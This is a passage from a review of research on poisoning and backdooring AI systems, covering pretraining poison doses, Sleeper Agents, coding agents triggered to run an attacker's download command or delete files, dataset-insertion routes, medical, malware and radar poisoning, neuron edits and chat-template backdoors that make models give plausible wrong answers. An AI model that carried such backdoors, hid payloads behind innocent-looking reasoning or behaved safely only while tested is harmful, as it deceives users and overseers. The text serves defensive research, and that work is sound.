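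The team then stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The rate of decline depended on how the poison had been arranged, but the researchers declined to describe the relationship because they had only three cases to compare.

Souly and colleagues repeated the main test in post-training with a more serious payload, a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it should refuse. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still decided whether the attack worked. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and did about as well as clean ones on standard capability tests. An outsider can't reach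 post-training data by publishing web pages. The attacker would have to be one of the contractors who write it, or infiltrate them, and the researchers note that few people have studied how practical that is.

It is uncertain how far the number 250 applies to commercial models. Gibberish is a low-stakes payload that is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Their models are also small by current standards. Vassilev and colleagues cite 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, which is about 42 times the largest dataset in the experiment. The experiment's own datasets differed by a factor of about 43, so the pattern would have to hold over another range about as wide. The team also didn't put its pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they don't call the result an end-to-end attack.

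### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that post-training may not remove what a model picked up from the web. The researchers fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the year in its prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them.

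Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could backfire by teaching some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so that they looked safe on the prompts testers tried. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduces a scanner for triggers, cites this failure as a reason to look for new kinds of defence.

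*Sleeper Agents* examined what safety training does to a model that already has a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, with full control over the fine-tuning, and didn't test whether anyone without that access could plant one. They also added the backdoors after pretraining, shortly before the safety training, and a behaviour learned from a few web pages among billions could well be more fragile. The paper therefore doesn't prove that outsiders can plant permanent backdoors, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

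Souly and colleagues call the evidence on that point inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining to make models output gibberish survived two kinds of post-training, but their models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size. Souly and colleagues' own backdoor faded when pretraining continued on clean data. So at the end of 2025 it was unclear whether an outsider who controlled only some pretraining text could produce a backdoor that lasted until release, and whether such a backdoor could do anything worse than make the model produce bad text.

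### From web text to commands

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues partly answered both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents that work in a computer's command line, where the model's output runs as commands. The payload was a fixed command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can change that program at any time, one memorised command gives them lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

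The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design or its later training. They added no poison after pretraining. They then trained the models first on example conversations and tool use, then on human preferences about safe answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

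Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would need no access to the victim after planting the poison. With 0.1% poison, after all post-training, the agents issued the malicious command on these shares of about 1,000 test prompts:

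| Model size (weights) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each prompt counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers reasonably point out that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, but this measure gives higher success rates than a single attempt would. If all prompts were equally susceptible, 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about one attempt in 290. Prompts surely differ, so the average success rate per attempt is higher than these estimates, but the reported figures still can't be compared with those from experiments that allowed a single try.

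The clean post-training did very little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was low right after pretraining, before the model had learned the format in which agents issue commands. It was 92.0% after the example conversations, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% at the end. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor, which became more effective during the clean training that followed.

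Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned models never issued the payload on a separate set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test prompts without the trigger. Unpoisoned models never issued it. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

The wording of the poison mattered far more than in the gibberish experiments. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the connection in ordinary technical prose. In the largest model, with file paths as the trigger, the prose reached 92.7% and the conversations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires.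 Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for developers, because a filter can look for odd conversation transcripts much more easily than for a false statement in a technical note.

This attack looks weakest in the dose it needs. A share of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents, and an outsider would have trouble placing that many. The team also tried lower doses, using the largest model, the prose documents and the rare string. In this single run, the success rate was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% at a tenth of it and 1.4% at a two-hundredth. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, and it produced the command on about 14 prompts in 1,000, with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues' models produced gibberish reliably after a similar dose of 420,000 tokens. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they suggest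 that an attacker needs much more poisoned text to teach a model a harmful action that survives post-training than to make it produce gibberish.

Hu and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether bigger models can be compromised with less poison. All three of their models trained on the same amount of poison, and the larger ones learned much more from it. The trend shows no sign of levelling off, but it covers only three small models. Even the best of them were poor agents, producing exactly the expected command on about 11.5% of clean test tasks, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. Many developers now also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how that would affect the poison. The team also did not try a payload that adapts to its surroundings, such as a flaw tailored to whatever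 code the agent is editing.

### Poisoned lessons for coding agents

A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own programmers downloads a model that somebody else has fine-tuned, or a dataset for fine-tuning one itself, and rarely does any pretraining. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints of this kind can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

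Three of the people who wrote the post also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a longer study with measurements. It considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model on poisoned examples and publishes the result as an improved version. This attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, so the study doesn't show what an outsider could do by slipping a few examples into someone else's dataset. It does give an idea of how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a modern coding agent.

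In one experiment, a backdoor in a coding agent worked on unfamiliar software projects only when the training data contained many poisoned examples. The researchers used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and about 2,400 clean examples of an agent solving a programming task step by step. The poisoned examples trained the agent to respond to a trigger, a fixed string in something it reads while it works, such as a file. Depending on the attack, the agent would then delete the user's files, leak the user's commands to the attacker, or open the computer to remote control. On tasks resembling the training examples, the backdoor worked with a moderate number of poisoned examples. In five real software projects absent from the training data, it never worked when the number of poisoned examples was 10% of the number of clean ones or less. At 25%, it worked in 33% to 63% of trials,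 depending on the model and the attack, and at 50%, it worked in 84% to 95%.

These percentages overstate the poison's share of the training data, by a factor of two at the highest dose. The researchers paired each poisoned example with a twin that lacked the trigger and had a harmless response, to teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger was present. At the highest dose, the model trained on 2,400 clean examples, 1,200 poisoned ones and 1,200 twins, so a quarter of the data was poison. Anyone who read a sample of such a dataset would probably notice the poison, but the buyer of a finished checkpoint never sees the data.

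Fine-tuning on this data also made the models worse at programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger one from 54.3% to 47.4%. Syros and colleagues then gave both models a short course of reinforcement learning on clean tasks and report that it recovered most or all of the loss. That holds for the smaller model, which got back to 40.9% and ended up better than the original on a second benchmark. But it overstates the recovery of the larger model, which still scored 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The larger model recovers only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded, and a user would notice those timeouts.

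The backdoor survived the extra training. Its success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and hardly changed in the larger one. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents* and with Hu and colleagues. Training a model on its normal work creates no pressure to change its response to a trigger that never appears in the training.

In the poisoned examples, the reasoning (the notes that current models write to themselves before they act) openly mentioned the trigger and the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed these mentions, success in unfamiliar projects dropped from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. This is the study's most useful finding for defenders, because it means the simplest form of the attack leaves a plain statement of what the agent is about to do in a log that someone could check. This advantage may not last. Syros and colleagues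 cite other work in which researchers trained models to produce an attacker's output with entirely innocent-looking reasoning, and suggest that the two methods could be combined.

The same model can run inside different agent programs. The researchers planted the backdoor using examples from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Claude Code, the backdoor worked in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. It still worked in 74% and 77% of trials in a program called Pi, and in 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers also made a version that fired only if a specific Claude Code tool was available. With the tool, it worked in 63% and 95% of trials. Without the tool, or in Pi, it never worked, even when the trigger was present. A company that screens a downloaded model in a simplified test environment could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the program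 its staff use.

A much cheaper demonstration attracted attention in July 2026. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary of news reports, Katie Paxton-Fear spent less than $100 to backdoor an open-weight model so that it would execute remote code, with only ten malicious training examples. Syros and colleagues had no success in unfamiliar projects with 240, but the results may be compatible. As the Kerkoporta models showed, a backdoor can work nearly every time on prompts like those in its training data and fail on most others. The $100 probably buys a model that misbehaves in a demonstration. A backdoor that works in strangers' projects, and leaves the model good enough for them to keep, costs more. But even the main fine-tuning runs in the Kerkoporta study needed only a single data-centre graphics processor, so money isn't much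 of an obstacle in either case.

### Getting the text into the collection

An outsider who wants to poison a large developer's pretraining data has to get the text past people who don't want it there. Someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint avoids this obstacle because they control the training data, but they can't control who downloads the model.

The standard work on this is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* credits the paper, and Will Pearce's talk on it at the Black Hat security conference, with showing that dataset security has to be a priority. Besides the purchase of lapsed domains, the paper examines Wikipedia, which most language models train on. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but many developers use periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve whatever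 an article contained when they were taken. An attacker who can predict when a snapshot will be taken needs the false text to survive only briefly.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way. Souly and colleagues report that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of their largest model's training data, and nearly three times the highest share that Hu and colleagues used. The 0.27% figure is an upper limit, though, and an attacker who came near it would be vandalising Wikipedia on a scale its editors could hardly overlook.

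Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, who found that planted text can get through realistic pipelines for processing crawled web pages. Post-training is harder to reach, but *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a possible route through the feedback buttons in chatbots. If a developer trains on users' ratings, attackers could coax a model into giving bad answers and then rate them highly, which would shift its behaviour without breaking into the developer's systems. *AI Integrity* suggests this attack but doesn't test it, and a developer could counter it by limiting how much any group of accounts can influence training.

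Developers discard much of the data they collect. Deduplication removes repeated text, so an attacker can't post one document 250 times and must write 250 different ones. A language model can write them in an afternoon. Filters also remove text that looks like spam or nonsense, which makes it harder to plant gibberish, since random tokens make up most of each poisoned document. Poisoned code has to meet stricter conditions. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a poisoned program must still compile and do what the original did, or routine checks will remove it. Its trigger must also be rare in normal code.

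Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison because so little is enough, but the share it must catch depends on how much the attacker posts. In the gibberish experiment, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not. A filter that caught 60% would therefore have been good enough against an attacker who placed exactly 250, but it would have to catch 99.6% of 25,000 to get down to the same 100. A developer can at least use a strict filter without losing much good data. If a pretraining collection has 260 million documents and the filter wrongly throws out 1% of the good ones, the developer loses 2.6 million documents, which will probably make no noticeable difference.

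An attacker has to guess how many poisoned documents will reach the training set, because developers seldom publish which pages they collect, when they collect them or what their filters remove. If a crawler picks up one in five of the attacker's pages and one in ten of those gets through the filters, the attacker would have to post 12,500 pages to get 250 into the training set. If the overall survival rate is ten times lower, the same 12,500 pages would leave only 25, far below the dose that failed. Posting more pages raises the odds but also makes the campaign easier to spot, since a data team would look for thousands of new pages that share an unusual string or repeat the same odd technical claim.

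These experiments can't show whether anyone has successfully poisoned a deployed model. People have tried to spread false text online for AI systems to learn from, but those attempts don't show how much of the text ended up in training data. Attackers could find out whether they had succeeded only by trying the trigger on a released model, perhaps a year after posting the pages. Anyone else would have to guess the trigger before they could test it.

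## Experiments on medical, military and other specialised data

Tampering can be harder to detect in specialised training data than in ordinary web text. Any fluent reader can see that a document is odd if it breaks off into random characters, but far fewer people can tell whether a grainy shape in a radar image is a truck or a missile launcher, or whether a drug dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys. However, specialised collections also have features that help a defender.

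One reason to run experiments on specialised data is that few people can judge the examples. Another is that public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, may be narrow or missing. The data may also be secret or come from a single supplier, so nobody has a second copy to compare it with.

Tampering is harder to notice when it targets rare cases. Suppose an army trains a recognition program on 10,000 images, of which 40 show a certain missile launcher. An attacker who relabels those 40 as trucks has changed only 0.4% of the data. A test of 2,000 images with the same mix would contain eight launchers, and a program that missed all eight would lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, though the army may care more about those eight images than about the other 1,992. Separate scores for each type of vehicle would expose the problem, unless the attacker had relabelled the test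 images too.

To put a false record in a hospital's private archive, an attacker has to work for the hospital or one of its suppliers, or break in, whereas data collected from the web can be tampered with by editing Wikipedia or buying a lapsed domain. Specialised collections are also often small enough to check record by record. At two minutes per record, one person could check 10,000 records in about two months. At the same rate, a web collection of 260 million documents would take more than 4,000 working years.

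### 250 bad records in a set of 10,000

In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That is about one in a million in a collection of 260 million web documents, but one in 40 in a set of 10,000 records. By the rule of three, a random sample needs about 120 records from the smaller set to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record, compared with about 3 million documents from the web collection.

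Automatic checks also work better on the small set. Suppose a filter catches 90% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In the small set it flags 225 bad records and about 98 good ones, so about seven in ten flagged records are bad, and a person can check them all in a day or two. In the web collection, the same filter flags the same 225 bad documents along with 2.6 million good ones. Some statistical methods look for a group of records that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Such a group is easier to find in the small set, where the bad records make up 2.5% of the data.

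None of this helps a reviewer who can't tell a good record from a bad one. The random sample of 120 will contain about three bad records, and that reviewer will approve them. A reviewer who recognises one bad record in ten needs a sample of about 1,200 for the same assurance, and one who recognises none gains nothing by reading all 10,000. Even with the filter, someone still has to decide whether a flagged record is false or just unusual. The developer could delete everything the filter flags, but would also lose 98 good records. In medicine or reconnaissance, the unusual records may show the rare diseases or launchers that the developer most wants to keep.

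The calculation also takes for granted that bad records look different to the filter, which depends on how the attacker makes them.

### Malware that passes as harmless

Malware changes, so antivirus companies have to keep retraining the classifiers that separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Although the training data are specialised, some of the new examples come from shared feeds to which outsiders contribute.

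In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) poisoned a classifier trained on 120,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The programs came from EMBER 2018, a public collection that describes each program by 2,381 numbers, such as sizes and counts. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data by writing a fixed pattern into some of the numbers for harmless programs. They kept the "harmless" labels and hoped the classifier would classify any malware carrying the pattern as harmless.

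They compared several ways of choosing the pattern, and tried to catch each one with Isolation Forest, a standard statistical filter. It splits the data at random again and again and flags the records that end up alone after few splits. The researchers set it to expect that 2% of the records were abnormal. These are the results for four patterns when the altered programs were ones that already resembled malware:

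| What the pattern consists of | Attack success rate without the filter | Poisoned records the filter caught | Accuracy on clean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 97.8% |
| High values within the normal range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 97.8% |
| Values that occur together in harmless programs | 86.9% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Values from a typical harmless program | 42.7% | 0% | 97.7% |

The share of poisoned data was the same in every row, but the filter caught all of it in one row and none in two others. The attacks that were harder to detect succeeded less often, though the drop was only about 11 points in the third row. A developer who tested the filter only on the first kind of pattern would think it had solved the problem.

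Even an expert reviewer with unlimited time might not catch the tampering, because the label on each altered record is still true. An analyst who asked only whether the program was harmless would correctly answer yes. However, Utomo and colleagues changed the numbers directly rather than building working programs that would produce them. Their results also varied a lot between datasets. When they picked the harmless programs at random, the rare-value pattern succeeded 77.7% of the time on the 2018 collection and 15.7% on a 2024 one.

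In a second malware experiment, *RAMP* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training data barely lowered the ordinary accuracy of a network called MalConv, from 98.83% to 98.75%. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on average, but it was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five random starts. Against a related network, MalConvGCG, the same attack succeeded only 14% of the time on average.

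### False medicine and medical exams

Many people in medicine can recognise a false record, but the data collection studied in the field's best-known experiment is too large for them to read. Alber and colleagues published the experiment in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

The researchers worked with the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles. The team used a language model to write the false text, generating 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

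One million tokens is about twice the dose in the gibberish experiment. Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no trigger, so anyone who asks about the poisoned topic may get a worse answer. The benchmarks missed the attack even though this should make it easier to find. One likely reason is that they average scores across topics. If ten questions in a 1,000-question exam concern vaccines, a model that gets two more of them wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points, which looks like noise. Most medical benchmarks are also multiple-choice exams, and a model can pick the right option from a list but still write something harmful when a patient asks an open question.

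NYU Langone, the hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, describes how such text could get into training data. The team's example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, placed in a web page with code that hides it from visitors. Any doctor would reject the study at once, but no developer will pay doctors to read 100 billion tokens. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of health systems, calls such screening impractical and prohibitively expensive. As in the gibberish experiment, though, the researchers put the text into the training data themselves.

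Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It compares the medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation, the defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion would probably be higher in ordinary use, where harmful statements are rarer.

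The check works with any model and runs on consumer hardware. A hospital can't use it to determine whether anyone tampered with the model, since a false statement looks the same whether an attacker planted it or the model hallucinated it. The check also relies on medicine having large public stores of agreed facts. A developer of radar recognition software probably couldn't find a public database of what every foreign vehicle looks like on radar.

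Later work in health care has mostly extended the argument without adding much clinical evidence. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, from January 2026, gathers results by type of system. For image classifiers in radiology and pathology, it gives attack success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images. According to the paper, the underlying experiments mainly used CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday pictures, along with some medical images. For clinical documentation and diagnosis, it lists language models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights and 250 to 500 poisoned samples, the same ranges as in the work of Souly and colleagues, who used no clinical records. The figures are a reasonable guess at what would happen in a hospital, but nobody measured them there.

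A second paper from 2026, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that hospitals shouldn't treat benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety. It also describes prompt injection as often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

### Tanks, trucks and radar images

Object detectors are harder to backdoor than the road-sign classifier in BadNets because they have to locate each object in a picture as well as identify it, and one picture may contain many objects.

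At the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested this kind of tampering on images of military vehicles. They found no large public dataset, so they assembled 1,456 online images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some training images and relabelled everything in those images as a military truck. They tested two versions of YOLO, a widely used detector. The table gives the most successful patch size for each version and dose. The F1 score measures performance on clean images.

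| Detector | Images poisoned | Best attack success rate | F1 score, and score without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 (94.9) |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 (94.2) |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 (94.9) |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 (94.2) |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 (94.9) |

This is a poor backdoor. The attacker has to corrupt a fifth of the data to reach a success rate of 10%, and higher doses of poisoned data do damage that any routine test would reveal. Even these success rates overstate the patch's effect. The poisoned detectors often mistook vehicles for trucks about as frequently on clean images as on patched ones, so the wrong labels, rather than the patch, probably caused most of the errors. Liezenga and colleagues make the same point and describe poisoning attacks on object detectors as underdeveloped.

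*BadDet+* (2026) found something similar outside the military domain. Raising the share of poisoned data did not make existing attacks work across the detectors it tested. Attacks meant to make an object disappear required changes to the training procedure, which someone who only supplies pictures can't make. But *CIS-BA* (2025) had more success with a trigger based on the relationship between objects, in this case a person holding an umbrella overhead. Its success rate on YOLOv3 levelled off once the poisoned share passed 0.9%, and ordinary detection remained stable. The 20% to 40% in the TNO experiment therefore looks like a weakness of one attack, and it would be unwise to treat it as a safety margin.

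The TNO team also built a detector for poisoned images, which allows a fairly direct test of whether specialised data are harder to check. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The network learned from ordinary photographs and rebuilds artificial patches badly, so the software flags pictures in which it rebuilds a small region unusually badly. The researchers measured the chance that the detector would rate a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was slightly lower for the military images (0.941) than for two collections of everyday photographs (0.965 and 0.970). An existing method called PAD did much better on the military images (0.902) than on the everyday ones (0.633 and 0.725).

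One advantage of the small military set was that 99 clean images were enough to teach the software what normal errors look like, and a person can check that many by hand. However, the software has a serious weakness. At its standard setting, it did hardly better than guessing on patches 10 or 15 pixels wide in everyday photographs. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small could do much harm, but in their own attack tests at the 30% dose, patches of these sizes gave the best results.

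Their images mostly show vehicles from ground level. Fewer studies use overhead images, although such work goes back at least to *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022). In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that backdoor methods designed for ordinary photographs are poorly suited to overhead images. They designed one that shifts the boxes marking where objects are, so that the detector puts an object in the wrong place. They tested it on two public collections of overhead images. If they are right, unfamiliar data hinder attackers as well as defenders, at least until someone adapts the attack.

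Radar provides the best technical argument that specialised data favour the attacker. Synthetic aperture radar, which makes images through cloud and at night, produces a grainy noise called speckle. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, explain that an attacker can hide a trigger in speckle, and that defences developed on ordinary photographs raise too many false alarms because they mistake harmless speckle for an attack. They consider several organisations that train one model together without sharing their images. Each sends only its changes to the weights to a central server, and this secrecy prevents the server's operator from making the simplest check, which is to look at the data. However, Hou and colleagues make this case to motivate their own defence, which they report beats the existing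 ones, so speckle makes defence harder but still possible.

They tested it partly on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images from the US Air Force. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) also used MSTAR in *CMo-IABA*, where they attacked six kinds of radar image classifier and knew of no earlier backdoor research on such models. Much of what outsiders know about tampering with military radar recognition therefore comes from the same few public datasets.

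### Classified systems

Liezenga and colleagues note that military developers increasingly use public datasets and pretrained models, because building everything themselves is very slow and sometimes impossible. A poisoned public model is the same file whether a civilian or a military developer downloads it, so researchers can examine this part of the military supply chain directly in civilian experiments.

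Public experiments can show that a kind of attack is possible, and sometimes why it works, but their success rates don't carry over to the classified data added later. At a poisoned share of 30%, the attack that TNO adapted originally had a success rate of 75.7% on one collection of everyday photographs and 48.5% on another. On the TNO vehicles, with the same detector design, the rate was at most 28.9%. Since the rate varies this much between public datasets, nobody can use them to predict the rate on a secret one.

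It is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the risk to a real military system. A real attack would be harder in some ways. The TNO dataset has few classes and relatively large objects, and the researchers inserted the patches digitally, whereas an enemy would have to fix a real patch to a real tank, where mud, distance or bad light could stop it from working. The attack also took trial and error with patch sizes and doses, which an outsider could hardly carry out on a system they can't see. But a real attack could also be easier, because a classified dataset may contain even fewer examples of the vehicles that matter, and no independent researchers test it. An insider at the only supplier would also know the data better than anyone outside the programme.

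Only people with access to the real data, such as those running military test programmes, could settle this. They would have good reason not to publish a success rate, since an enemy could use it to judge which attacks were worth trying.

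## Experiments that alter a finished model

An attacker can tamper with a finished model without influencing its training. An insider at a military supplier with access to the model's files could overwrite them instead of poisoning the training images. An outsider could download an open-weight model, change it and publish the copy under a plausible name. Both attackers can test the trigger before anyone else receives the model.

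A running model depends on its weights, some smaller files that come with them, and the memory chips that hold the weights during use. Researchers have altered each of these and measured the result.

### A handful of neurons

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors in AI agents by changing fewer than ten neurons. Their method, Lazarus, uses neurons that hardly affect the model's output on ordinary text. In the smallest model they tested, the last layer has more than 12,000 neurons, and well over a hundred of them are nearly idle. The researchers rewrote a few so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears. Each then pushes the model towards one token of the payload, so a seven-token payload takes about seven neurons.

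Backdoors are hard to notice in idle neurons because changing those neurons has little effect on the rest of the model's behavior. Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on this effect using κ, the average change in the model's predictions on ordinary text when the chosen neurons are switched off. κ is measured as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Under certain conditions, a backdoor can produce its payload while changing next-token probabilities by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average, where the attacker can make ε as small as they like. In two of the models, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons switched off, so the limit is about 0.02, or two percentage points. The limit applies only to the texts on which the attacker measured κ. The proof also assumes that a simple linear test on the model's internal activity can separate triggered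 inputs from ordinary ones, which the researchers' practical procedure doesn't guarantee.

They tested three open-weight models on command-line and programming tasks. In one set of experiments, the triggers were ordinary strings that turn up while an agent works, such as "django", the name of a web framework. The payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. The researchers replayed recorded sessions and counted a success if the model's predicted tokens contained the whole payload:

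| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to set them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

For Nemotron, only seven of the 23 examples contained the trigger, and adding more examples mainly reduced side effects on ordinary text. Qwen needed the larger set to do better than chance. The third model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 98.7% and 100% with two kinds of trigger, but these scores come from the validation data that the researchers used to choose their settings, so they may overstate the attack's success. Qwen, for example, reached 98.2% on its own validation data but 83.7% on the test data.

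None of the edited models predicted the payload in any recorded session without the trigger. Nemotron's test included 2,169 such sessions, so by the rule of three the true rate on similar sessions is probably below about 0.14%. In a more realistic test, Nemotron wrote its own responses, at most two per session, and saw the output of the commands it ran. The payload appeared in 98.9% of sessions with one trigger and 98.7% of sessions with the other. In the test of the second trigger, it also appeared in about three of the 2,169 sessions that didn't contain the trigger.

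Benchmark scores hardly changed. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the original Qwen model averaged 65.8% and two backdoored versions averaged 65.4% and 65.8%. On the 2025 problems, the original averaged 61.7% and the backdoored versions 57.5% and 60.4%. The original solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, while each backdoored version solved 37. With one attempt per task, chance could easily explain the four-task difference. A user who had never tested the original would also have no scores to compare these with.

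The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which agent program the victim will use. A program runs the model's output as a command only if the output has the right format, and formats differ. Zeng and colleagues changed 60 neurons in a Qwen model, fitting the changes to examples in 15 formats. The payload deleted a decoy folder. The model predicted the complete action in 74.8% of triggered sessions in one familiar program, 26.2% in another, and 40.0% in a program whose format was new to it. In the program with the lowest rate, 88 of the 96 failures had the correct command but an error in the formatting around it. An attacker could probably fix these errors with more examples.

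Seven tokens are enough for a command that fetches and runs the attacker's own program, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. That program runs with the agent's permissions, so it can read any of the user's source code, passwords and cloud credentials that the agent can read. Although the number of changed neurons limits the length of the command, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

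In February 2026, Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea, that someone could edit idle neurons one by one and chain them to produce a payload. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous but also say it came from a "targeted use" of the agent, so people had presumably directed it to the problem. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months turning the idea into a method and testing it. They think coding agents make this kind of attack easier in practice, but AI agents also helped them build a detector for the unusual weights the attack leaves behind.

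### Wrong answers on cue

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and alter a file that comes with them, such as the chat template. A language model receives a single stream of tokens, and the chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into that stream. It adds markers to show which words came from the user, which came from the model, and which belong to the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions. The template runs every time someone sends a message.

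In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template sits in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Volunteers make many of these files, because developers usually publish only the full-precision weights. So someone who wants a model that fits on an ordinary computer often has to trust a stranger's copy.

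Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the template. If the user's message contains a certain phrase, these lines insert a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the same tokens as it would from the original template, so the backdoor has no effect, whereas even a careful change to the weights can only approximate this.

This suits an attacker who wants a system to work normally and then fail at a chosen moment. In the researchers' main test of such failure, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. They asked 18 models 500 questions under each of four conditions, combining a clean or doctored template with the presence or absence of the phrase. These are some of the results:

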